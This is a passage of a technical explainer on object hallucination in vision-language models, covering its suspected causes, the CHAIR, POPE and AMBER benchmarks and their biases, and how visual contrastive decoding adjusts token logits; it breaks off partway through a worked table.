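# Contrastive decoding and preference training against object hallucination in vision-language models

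## How a vision-language model comes to name objects that are not there

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image. People use such models to caption photographs and to answer questions about them. The text usually reads well, so it is easy to miss when a model names an object that isn't in the picture. Given a photograph of a kitchen sink, the open model InstructBLIP described two sinks and a dishwasher, then added "a spoon, a fork, and a knife". *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) prints this caption with a score for each object, which measures how strongly the model's internal representation of the picture points to that object's name. The sink scores 97.07%, while the knife scores 0.3%, which marks it as an invention.

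Object hallucination is the error of naming an object that is not in the image, or affirming its presence when asked. The error predates today's chat models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found an invented object in 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions that systems of the time wrote for a standard set of photographs. The most common invented object was a dining table. Contrastive decoding and preference training are two families of methods that try to make the correct word more probable than the invented one. Contrastive decoding adjusts the scores the model assigns to possible next words as it writes, while preference training changes the model's weights.

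### From picture to sentence

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numerical vectors. A projection, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for text. The language model then takes the converted image and the user's question and writes the answer.

Much of the research uses one open model, the version of LLaVA-1.5 with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and its projection passes each image to the decoder as 576 tokens. LLaVA's developers kept the encoder fixed and trained the projection and the decoder, while InstructBLIP's developers trained only the part between the encoder and the decoder. In such designs, the image enters once, at the start. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in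 Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that from then on, a decoder pretrained on text drives what the model writes.

That decoder works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes one at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

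p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(w) is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation with the longer input.

When a model names an object that is not in the picture, the error can affect the rest of the caption. For example, a model that invents a cat may then invent a chair. Rohrbach and colleagues ran one captioning system twice, the second time with a ban on every object absent from the picture. After an invented word, the rest of the sentence differed from the version produced under the ban 47.3% of the time.

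### Two candidate words

Suppose the sink photograph shows a sponge, the description has reached "next to the sink there is a", and the main candidates are "knife" and "sponge". Both probabilities have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels when one divides them:

p(knife) / p(sponge) = exp(z(knife) − z(sponge))

The ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. "Knife" is about 2.7 times as probable as "sponge" whether their logits are 5 and 4 or 105 and 104. If a method lowers the logit of "knife" by 2, the ratio falls to about 0.37, and "sponge" becomes the more probable word.

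The effect of such a change on the output depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring word, so the output changes only if a different word moves into first place. It picks "knife" whether the difference is 0.1 or 10. With sampling, every change in the difference alters the probabilities, but the lower-scoring word can still be chosen. At a difference of −2, "knife" would be chosen about 12% of the time if these were the only two words available.

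The same arithmetic applies to a yes/no question such as "Is there a knife in the image?", where the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" is exactly the log-odds of the answer. It also applies when the competing token names no object, such as a full stop that would have ended the sentence one object earlier.

Both families of methods change this difference. Contrastive decoding adds a correction computed from a second, deliberately impaired run of the model. Preference training, for instance with the DPO loss, adjusts the parameters so that better responses become more likely relative to worse ones. Neither requires an explanation of why "knife" scored higher in the first place, but their designers usually had one in mind.

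### Why the wrong word wins

The most commonly suspected cause is the language prior, the model's expectation of the next word based on text alone. After "kitchen" and "sink", for example, "knife" is a plausible guess even without seeing the image. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this idea with two models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. Captioning systems that invented many objects tended to make the same mistakes as the text-only model, while those that invented few made mistakes more like the image-only model's. However, these captioning systems were small recurrent networks built before large language models.

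In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested newer models by adding noise to pictures. As they added more noise to a photograph with a black banana, the probability of "black" fell and the probabilities of "yellow" and "green", the usual banana colours, rose. This shows what a model falls back on when a picture is hard to make out, but it is weaker evidence about errors on clean photographs.

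*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that, in clean photographs, object hallucination comes mainly from the language model. The researchers collected questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly on POPE, a benchmark about whether a given object is in the picture, and put them to the CLIP encoder alone. CLIP answered 83% of them correctly, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect the objects.

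The other reported figures weaken that conclusion. CLIP's precision was 83.71% and its recall 98.33%. If "object present" is the positive class, as is normal for POPE, the figures together imply that about 82% of the failed questions concerned objects that were in the picture, and that the vision-language model had wrongly answered "no". Answering "yes" every time would have scored nearly as well as CLIP. On the remaining questions, where the vision-language model had said an absent object was present, CLIP rejected the object only about 15% of the time.

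Ren and colleagues also measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) between the model's answer distributions with and without the image. It was 0.46 on failed questions and 1.20 on the others, so the image changed the wrong answers less. This is what we would expect if the model relied on its language prior. But if these are the same failed questions as before, most of them concern objects the model overlooked.

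Evidence from inside the models is mixed. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of LLaVA-1.5. Using states from layer 8 onwards, they could determine whether an object was in the image, yet the model still wrongly answered "yes", an answer that formed around layer 12.

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added heavy noise to the image tokens, restored one component of the network at a time to its undisturbed state, and measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong answers returned. In all five open models they examined, some components mattered more when the answer was right and others when it was wrong. Damping the error-linked components reduced hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. This is causal evidence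 that identifiable parts of the network push towards the false answer, but it does not show that those parts store habits of language. On the questions the models got wrong, the components that normally carry the image's support for the right answer mostly pushed towards the wrong one. This fits poorly with any account in which the image supports the right answer and the text simply overrides it.

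A related explanation is that certain objects often appear together in the training data. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that models invented a laptop alongside a real cat, and a chair alongside a real dog. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave each description a co-occurrence score and found higher scores for descriptions that contained invented objects. However, their formula adds up terms only for invented objects, so a description with none automatically scores zero.

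*Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) reports that 20% of the objects LLaVA hallucinated were the ones that appeared most often in the training data with an object the description had already named. For mPLUG-Owl, another open model, the share was 16%. The test is strict because it counts only the single most frequent companion, but it leaves most hallucinations unexplained. Even the 20% doesn't show how many hallucinations co-occurrence caused, because real objects also have regular companions. The association between co-occurrence and hallucination is well documented, but how many errors it produces is still unknown.

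A model may name an absent object because it has weak visual evidence. *Watch Closely* (2025) points to small objects, which the visual part of the model may miss or misdescribe. In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 200 photographs that reliably led the model to invent objects. For each invented object, they found the five image tokens to which the model gave most attention (the weight it places on each part of its input) and replaced them with zeros. About 74% of the invented objects vanished from the descriptions. Zeroing eight tokens removed around 80% of invented objects and roughly 10% of real ones. In one picture of a fruit stand, zeroing three tokens removed the invented apples and oranges, and the description then included the kiwis that were really there.

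Jiang and colleagues saw something similar when they subtracted an object's text representation from the image representations. In LLaVA this erased 86% of invented objects and 6.9% of real ones. Both experiments suggest that there is often some visual evidence for an invented object, such as a patch that looks enough like an apple, but that this evidence is weaker than for a real object. Che and colleagues chose photographs that were troublesome, so we can infer little about ordinary pictures from their percentages.

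Low overall attention to the image is a popular explanation for invented objects, but a poor one, at least for LLaVA-1.5. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can make invented objects appear to get less attention. Attention to the image falls as a description grows, and invented objects tend to come late. At the same position in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, invented words mostly got as much image attention as correct ones, or more. Repetition also skews the averages, because first mentions get more attention and correct objects are repeated more often. Among first mentions alone, the gap largely disappeared.

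Models tend to hallucinate objects late in a description, which is one of the more consistent findings in the field. Rohrbach and colleagues found that hallucinated objects appeared, on average, at the sixth word of nine-word captions, and Zhou and colleagues found them concentrated towards the end of much longer texts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that mistakes accumulate. *Watch Closely* mentions that the image makes up a shrinking share of the input as the text grows. Token counts alone give this explanation only limited support, because in LLaVA-1.5 the 576 image tokens still outnumber a 100-token description by more than five to one.

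Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, doubted that length itself causes hallucinations. In one test they cropped photographs to about a third of their area. In another they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinated objects appear earlier in the answer. They suggest that the model runs out of things it can recognise and adds plausible ones because a description is supposed to sound complete. They also asked about each picture in five different ways, and only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one answer. Random drift would be unlikely to produce the same objects so often. These results are good evidence against length as the cause, but cropping also removes visual evidence, which could also explain the earlier hallucinations in that test.

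The scene, the objects that usually appear with an absent object, and the text already written can all make a model more likely to name it. *VisER* (2026) illustrates this with examples that mislead existing detectors. If a model invents a knife beside a sink, any of these influences could explain the error, and the caption doesn't show which one shifted the logits toward "knife".

### Two places to intervene

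A developer can shift that difference while the model generates text, using contrastive decoding, or beforehand, using preference training. Contrastive decoding leaves the parameters unchanged and needs no training data, but it requires a second full or partial run of the model at every token. Preference training requires pairs of responses to the same image and a person or another program to judge which response is better, but afterwards the model generates text at its normal speed.

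Removing one wrong word does not guarantee a better description. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a different kitchen photograph, for which the original model correctly named a refrigerator but invented an oven. Light retraining removed the oven but introduced another object that the photograph does not show. Combining the retraining with a control on the model's attention removed the oven and kept the refrigerator, but made the caption shorter and less fluent.

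The problem is still open in 2026. The five models that Liu and colleagues tested, including the recent Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, wrongly answered "yes" to between 12.6% and 15.9% of questions about absent objects chosen to suit the scene. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that are applied while a model generates text. They used three 7-billion-parameter models and found that when error rates fell, the models often named fewer of the real objects too.

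## 2018 to 2023: counting invented objects with CHAIR, POPE and AMBER

Researchers need an automatic way to count invented objects, because checking thousands of descriptions against photographs by hand is slow and expensive. Most papers on contrastive decoding and preference training report scores on at least one of three tests. CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with a list of what the photograph contains. POPE is a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is there. AMBER has a description task and yes/no questions, and also measures how many of the real objects a description names.

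### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, in their 2018 study of captioning systems. It consists of two rates:

per-object rate = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

per-caption rate = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Papers usually write these as CHAIRi and CHAIRs (for "instance" and "sentence"). Lower is better for both.

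The photographs come from COCO, a collection in which annotators labelled objects from 80 everyday categories, such as person, dog and dining table, and wrote several captions for each picture. To find the objects in a new caption, a program splits it into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms for the 80 categories. "Player", for instance, counts as a person. A separate rule handles compounds, so "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog.

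An object counts as present if it appears in either the labels or the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that with only one of these sources, the program marked too many correct words as inventions. COCO's annotators labelled dining tables, but people who write captions also say "table" when they mean a coffee table or a side table. The captions are incomplete too, because people leave out much of what they can see.

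In one example, a system described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but the picture showed no bench. The caption names three objects, one of them invented, so its per-object rate is 33%, and it counts as a failure in the per-caption rate. CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, gave this caption 0.87 and a correct caption without the bench only 0.54. Training one system for a higher CIDEr score raised its per-caption rate from 8.4% to 13.6%.

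Researchers now apply CHAIR to much longer texts. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses a common setup of 500 random photographs from COCO's validation set, with up to 512 new tokens per description. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses a typical prompt, "Please help me describe the image in detail." The per-caption rate then covers a whole paragraph, and it rises with the number of objects mentioned. If each mention had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with three objects would contain at least one error 14% of the time, and a description with ten objects would contain at least one 40% of the time.

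Small changes in the prompt can change the score a lot. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the first version of LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average caption length rose from 64 to 91 words, the per-object rate from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the per-caption rate from 32.7% to 62.7%. On the per-object rate, LLaVA went from slightly better than MultiModal-GPT to slightly worse.

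Word matching also goes wrong in longer texts. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that CHAIR counts a "toilet seat" as a chair because "seat" is on its list of synonyms. When a model described a fruit display as an inviting sight for shoppers, CHAIR recorded the shoppers as an invented person. Kaul and colleagues compared a sample of CHAIR's results with human judgement and estimated that 91% of the objects it marked as invented really were. Their own method, which uses several language models to read the description, reached 96%.

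CHAIR can also make the opposite error and miss an invented object. If a model mentions a fountain that isn't in a photograph of a park, its score stays the same, because "fountain" isn't one of the 80 categories. In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to pick out the objects in a caption, then compared their meanings with those of the objects known to be in the picture. This method found 13.6% more invented objects than CHAIR in a set of COCO captions, and 30.8% more in nocaps, a collection with many objects outside COCO's categories.

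OpenCHAIR, which the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes, uses pictures from an image generator, so it can cover a much wider range of objects. A language model decides which objects in a description are invented. Despite this wider range, OpenCHAIR agreed less closely with human judgments than the version of CHAIR in AMBER did. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several benchmarks with the judgments of people who looked for any kind of hallucination, and reported correlations of 0.68 for OpenCHAIR and 0.88 for AMBER's version of CHAIR.

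A description can also avoid errors by containing almost nothing. Kaul and colleagues note that a model could name one object correctly, answer "A natural scene" for every other photograph, and get a perfect score. If the model never named an object from the list, the per-object rate would be zero divided by zero, a problem that *OVFact* (2025) raises for individual captions. Rohrbach and colleagues had already called in 2018 for further measures that account for missed objects.

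### POPE

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid CHAIR's dependence on prompts and word lists. They took 500 photographs from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions about each in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the questions are about objects that are present and three are about absent ones.

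POPE has three versions, which choose the absent objects in different ways. The random version draws them from all the categories missing from the picture. The popular version takes the missing categories that are most common in the whole dataset. The adversarial version takes the missing categories that most often appear with the objects in the picture, so a photograph of a laptop on a desk might prompt a question about a keyboard. InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones.

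Besides accuracy, papers usually report F1. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, recall is the share of present objects for which the model says "yes", and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main measure, but it favours models that tend to say "yes". A model that always says "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. A model that picks "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability gets only 50%, although it is no worse at identifying objects. The first LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions, so its F1 of 67.0% is little evidence of skill.

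A weaker lean toward "yes" or "no" is harder to notice. Suppose POPE asks about six objects, of which three are in the photograph (an umbrella, a bench and a dog) and three are absent (a handbag, a chair and a car). A cautious model says "yes" only to the umbrella and the bench. A bolder one says "yes" to all three real objects and to the handbag. Each makes one mistake, so both have an accuracy of 83%. But the bolder model has the higher F1, 86% against 80%, even though it is the only one that invented an object. The difference in their lean shows up in their yes rates, which are 33% for the cautious model and 67% for the bolder one.

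A POPE score is hard to interpret without the model's yes rate. If a base model often overlooks objects, making it say "yes" more readily can raise both accuracy and F1 without making it any better at telling present objects from absent ones. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) observed this with some forms of contrastive decoding.

Li and colleagues argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 scores on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for CHAIR's per-object rate across four caption prompts. But this is weak evidence for POPE's stability, because all four F1 scores lay between 66.67% and 68.65%, close to what a model gets by always saying "yes". A model that says "yes" to nearly everything will get nearly the same score whatever the wording.

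Yan and colleagues ran a harsher test on 20 versions of nine open models, negating the questions so that every correct answer flipped. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the original questions and on the negated ones was only 0.36. Alibaba's Qwen-VL fell from 79.1% to 50.0% accuracy and answered "yes" to just 2.1% of the negated questions. The team attributes the changes to models' tendencies to favor "yes" or "no", though some of the drop may come from trouble with negation, which a model can have even if it recognizes the objects in the picture. The team also judged about 16% of the POPE samples it checked to be invalid, mainly because of errors in COCO's labels, which the later RePOPE project set out to correct.

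It is also unclear whether a model's yes/no answers match its free-form descriptions of a picture. Li and colleagues found close agreement. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, another open model, 5 of 1,445 such objects appeared. However, InstructBLIP's captions in their CHAIR tests averaged only about eight words, and captions that short mostly name the obvious objects.

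Kaul and colleagues ranked 11 models on POPE and on their own test of long descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Eleven models is a small sample, but the result gives little reason to expect a gain on POPE to carry over to long descriptions.

Kaul and colleagues also asked about all 80 categories in each of 5,000 photographs, instead of the handful that POPE selects. LLaVA-1.5's F1 dropped from 86.1% to 69.7%, and its precision from 81.9% to 58.7%. They conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. But part of the drop comes from asking about more absent objects. Suppose a picture contains 3 of the 80 categories, and a model recognises all three but answers "yes" for 4% of absent objects. Its precision would be 96% if it were asked about equal numbers of present and absent objects. If it were asked about all 80 categories,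 the same model would make about three false claims per picture, and its precision would fall to about 50%.

Li and colleagues also built POPE questions for two more image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, using an automatic segmentation program to label the objects. The set now used covers three collections and three ways of choosing absent objects, for a total of 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). *Staying VIGILant* (2026) describes POPE scores as beginning to saturate for the best models and gives this as a reason to prioritise AMBER as well.

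### AMBER

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed *AMBER* to test both descriptions and yes/no questions without paying for a language model to judge the answers. Because they worried that models had already trained on the usual labelled photographs, they took pictures from COCO's 2014 test set, whose labels are not public, and from Unsplash, a free photo site. They kept 1,004 pictures with clear content and well-defined objects, and discarded those that were too hard to label fully. This selection makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves few of the cluttered or ambiguous scenes in which a model might struggle.

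Several groups of annotators labelled each picture, and the researchers reconciled and checked the results. The labels cover every visible object, including background such as carpet and floor, and span 337 kinds of object. Annotators recorded objects' attributes, such as colour, number and action, and which objects touch each other. They also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate in that scene.

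For the description task, the prompt is "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from the response and keeps those that appear anywhere in AMBER's list of annotated objects. Call the remaining set R, the objects labelled in the picture A, and the tempting absent objects H. With |R| for the number of objects in R, and R ∩ A for the objects in both sets, the measures are:

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

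Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Cog = |R ∩ H| / |R|

Hal = the share of responses in which CHAIR is above zero

Cover is the new element. Cog measures how often a model names the objects that annotators expected to tempt it.

One caption for the earlier photograph of a woman, umbrella, bench and dog names the woman, the umbrella, the bench and a handbag. One of the four objects it names is invented, so its CHAIR is 25%. It includes three of the four real objects, so its Cover is 75%. If the annotators had listed the handbag as a tempting object, its Cog would also be 25%. Another caption names only the woman, so its CHAIR is 0% and its Cover is 25%. This caption scores better on CHAIR and Hal but much worse on Cover. Which caption is more useful depends on the reader. Someone who relies on the caption because they can't see the picture may prefer a short, correct answer, or may want to know about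 the dog.

The two captions also show why CHAIR figures from COCO and AMBER aren't directly comparable. Rohrbach and colleagues' per-object rate pools all mentions, so one invented object in five gives 20%. Wang and colleagues average the rates of individual responses, which gives 12.5%.

Noun extraction also causes some errors. Wang and colleagues mention that the program may count "orange" as a fruit when the word describes a colour, or the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. Objects missing from the list of 337 drop out of R, so a model can invent them without affecting the score.

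Longer answers tend to raise both Cover and Hal, as Wang and colleagues found by cutting responses off at different lengths. Prompt wording also has a strong effect. When Yan and colleagues changed "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", one version of InstructBLIP went from 81 words per response to 11, and its CHAIR score fell from 8.5% to 3.1%. A method could produce a similar improvement just by shortening responses, so some researchers began to compare methods at equal coverage in 2026.

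AMBER's yes/no part has 4,924 questions about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. The attribute questions cover, for example, whether a dog is lying down or whether there are a certain number of dogs, and the relation questions cover whether two objects touch. The existence questions use only the tempting absent objects, so the correct answer is always "no". The first LLaVA got 4.4% of the existence questions right, LLaVA-1.5 got 71.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4V got 89.6%.

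AMBER's F1 uses the same formula as POPE's, but with "no" in place of "yes". Precision is the share of "no" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions with the true answer "no" that the model gets right. The combined score is then

AMBER score = (100 − CHAIR + F1) / 2

with both quantities in percent. Wang and colleagues used it in November 2023 to rank nine models, most of them open models of about 7 billion parameters:

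| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Cog | F1 | AMBER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 2.6 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 | 1.9 | 84.9 | 89.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8 | 52.2 | 38.2 | 4.4 | 81.7 | 86.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 10.6 | 52.0 | 39.9 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 4.2 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 57.2 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
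| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 11.3 | 64.7 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA | 11.5 | 51.0 | 48.8 | 5.5 | 32.7 | 60.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6 | 50.1 | 76.1 | 11.5 | 18.9 | 48.7 |

The table shows how differently the measures can rank models, although developers have long since replaced these ones. GPT-4V had the lowest share of invented objects, yet more of its responses contained an invention than Qwen-VL's or CogVLM's. It also named more of the real objects, and each object named is another chance to make a mistake. CogVLM beat LLaVA-1.5 on all four description measures but finished just behind it overall because its yes/no answers were worse.

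The combined score can reward a model for ignoring the questions. If the attribute and relation questions are split about evenly between "yes" and "no", which fits the published figures, the answer to about two-thirds of all the questions is "no". A model that always said "no" would then have 67% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 80%, higher than six of the nine models. If it also named only one obvious object in each picture, its CHAIR would be zero and its AMBER score about 90, roughly level with Qwen-VL in second place. The problem would show up in accuracy and Cover, but the combined score includes neither. Unlike POPE's F1, which rewards a bias towards "yes", AMBER's rewards a bias towards "no".

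### Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench

Papers on preference training often report two further benchmarks that use a language model in the evaluation. One is Object HalBench, which *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used to test its training method. It works much like CHAIR. The model being tested writes detailed descriptions of COCO photographs, ChatGPT picks out the objects they mention, and any object missing from COCO's human-made labels counts as invented. The benchmark reports the share of responses that contain an invented object and the share of object mentions that are invented.

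Yu and colleagues also used the benchmark to examine how the scene affects hallucination. They took the ten objects most common in living rooms and measured how often LLaVA-1.5 invented them. The average rate was 25.2% across all pictures and 41.8% in pictures of living rooms. Object HalBench figures from different papers may not be comparable, however, because the method of extracting objects varies. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), for example, describes extracting them by exact word matching.

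MMHal-Bench has a broader range of questions. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wrote its 96 questions for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. Each is about a different picture, and together they cover eight types of question and 12 groups of objects. Some concern attributes, counts or positions, and others ask about something that isn't in the picture. GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the pictures, using the question, the model's answer, the names of the objects in the picture and a reference answer written by a person. It agreed with human judges 94% of the time on whether answers from two models contained hallucinations.

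Yan and colleagues compared scores across more models and found weaker agreement, with a correlation of 0.75 between MMHal-Bench and human evaluation. The correlation for POPE was 0.96, though yes/no answers are much easier to judge. MMHal-Bench is also so small that a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues also chose questions that would make the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate. Its starting score is therefore unusually low, and a modified version that is no better overall could appear to improve just by making its mistakes on other questions. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and recommend testing a model's general helpfulness alongside MMHal-Bench.

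## 2022 to 2023: the first contrastive decoding for images

Contrastive decoding began in 2022 as a way to improve the prose of text-only language models. These models tend to repeat themselves when they always choose the most probable words, and to wander off the subject when they sample. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Contrastive Decoding* that small language models have the same faults more severely, and used this to steer a larger model.

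They ran two models from the same family side by side, for example a version of OPT with 13 billion parameters and one with 125 million, and scored each possible next token by the difference:

score(w) = log p_large(w) − log p_small(w)

A repetitive word gets a low score because the small model also gives it a high probability. A word gets a high score when it is likely only under the large model, for example because it completes a fact the small model never learned. In one example, the large model put much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which were already in the text, and only 10% on the correct continuation, "1961". The subtraction moved "1961" above both. Human judges picked the resulting texts as more coherent 2.6 times as often as texts from nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens.

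Scoring words by the difference alone can go badly wrong, because the difference doesn't show how probable a word was to begin with. In the same example, the large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's probability was about 37,500 times lower, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. A correct word can also score too low. After "unic", both models gave the "orn" that completes "unicorn" a probability of about 99%, so the difference was almost zero and worse continuations scored higher.

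Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility constraint. A token stays in the running only if

p_large(w) ≥ ρ × p_large(top token)

With ρ at 0.1, the value they used throughout, "NetMessage" is excluded and "1961" ranks first. After "unic", only "orn" remains, so it is chosen whatever its score. When they removed the constraint, the output's score on MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

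The choice of weaker model also matters. A very crude one that used only the last two words lowered MAUVE to 0.73, because its mistakes were unlike those of the large model. In summarisation, where small models already write decent summaries, subtracting one gave worse results than using no contrast. Applying the idea to images therefore requires a second run that makes the same mistakes as the first, only more strongly.

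### The same subtraction with and without evidence

The formula that image researchers later adopted keeps the stronger run's own score and adds the difference to it. If z(w) is a token's logit in the original run and z′(w) its logit in the contrast branch (the impaired second run), the new score is

s(w) = (1 + α) × z(w) − α × z′(w)

The contrast strength α sets how much the difference counts, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) shows that, before rescaling, the method multiplies each token's original probability p by (p / p′)^α, where p′ is the token's probability in the contrast branch. This raises the token's value when p is greater than p′.

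They found that large values of α could reduce accuracy. With a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at α = 0.25, but fell to 44.6% at α = 1. On a trivia test that needed recall but no reasoning, the method lowered the score by about two points.

In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (May 2023) ran the same model twice, once with a document and a question about it and once with only the question. Given a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered "Two" when asked how many it had won, which matched its older training data. Subtracting the second run's scores reduces the influence of that training data. On questions whose documents contradicted what the model had learned, LLaMA with 30 billion parameters went from 9.6% to 37.7% correct. Both figures come from greedy decoding,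 so less random sampling can't explain the improvement.

Two months later, Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, did the same with images. They trained a captioning model to work both with and without the image, then contrasted the two sets of logits. At a setting equivalent to α = 1, "birds" became "crested cranes". Another network picked out the right photograph from the caption 44.6% of the time, up from 26.5%. But the captions became less like the ones people write, and their CIDEr score fell from 126.1 to 78.6. Kornblith and colleagues were aiming for specificity and didn't measure hallucination, although a more specific word is easier to get wrong.

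### How Visual Contrastive Decoding works

Leng and colleagues used the subtraction to reduce object hallucination and removed the need for training. They called the method Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD). The code repository, DAMO-NLP-SG's *Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), dates the code to 28 November 2023 and the paper to the following day.

VCD's contrast branch is the same model looking at a spoiled copy of the picture. The copy comes from adding random noise in many small steps:

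v(t) = √(1 − γ) × v(t−1) + √γ × noise

Here v(0) is the original picture, and each step fades it a little and mixes in fresh noise. Leng and colleagues give γ as 0.1, with 999 steps for POPE and 500 for their other tests. Taken literally, these numbers would wipe out the picture, since its values would shrink to about 0.003% of their original size after only 200 steps. Yet they report that LLaVA-1.5 does worse on POPE as the number of steps grows, so each step probably changed the picture less than these numbers imply. If nothing were left of the picture, the second run would measure the language prior alone, but a half-visible picture still gives the model some evidence about the objects.

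The team chose noise because they expected a model to rely more on patterns learned in training when the image is unclear. Besides the black banana described earlier, they found that models given noisy images more often hallucinated objects that are common in COCO and objects that usually appear with a dining table.

At each step of the answer, the model runs once with the clean picture and once with the noisy one, using the same question and the same text so far. VCD combines the two sets of logits with the formula above, drops the implausible tokens, chooses one of those that remain, and appends it to both inputs. The second pass roughly doubles the computation per token. Contrastive decoding for text had needed much less extra computation because the second model was small. O'Brien and Lewis put the increase at 3.25% for theirs.

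The plausibility constraint is the one from 2022, applied to the run with the clean picture, and it is there for the same reason. Even with a ruined picture, a model's scores still reflect grammar and common sense, so subtracting them everywhere would also penalize grammatical, sensible text. With ρ = 0.1, a token's logit must be within about 2.3 of the highest one. VCD therefore can't recover a correct token if the run with the clean picture made it less than a tenth as probable as the wrong token it ranked first.

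VCD needs the constraint less than the original method did, because the clean run's logit stays in the score. At α = 1, the "NetMessage" figures would give that token a weight of about 0.0001 before rescaling, far below that of any ordinary word. Sampling from a vocabulary of tens of thousands could still occasionally pick such a token.

### When the subtraction favours the right word

Suppose a photograph shows a plate with a fork beside it but no knife, and the description has reached "next to the plate is a". Rewriting the formula as s(w) = z(w) + α × (z(w) − z′(w)) shows that each word gets a bonus in proportion to how far its logit falls when noise spoils the picture. The gap between the two words is then

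s(fork) − s(knife) = [z(fork) − z(knife)] + α × [fall(fork) − fall(knife)]

where fall(w) = z(w) − z′(w). "Fork" gains on "knife" only if its logit falls more. To overtake "knife", the difference between the two falls, multiplied by α, must exceed the original lead.

Here is a case where the method works, with α = 1:

| | Clean picture | Noisy picture | Fall | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
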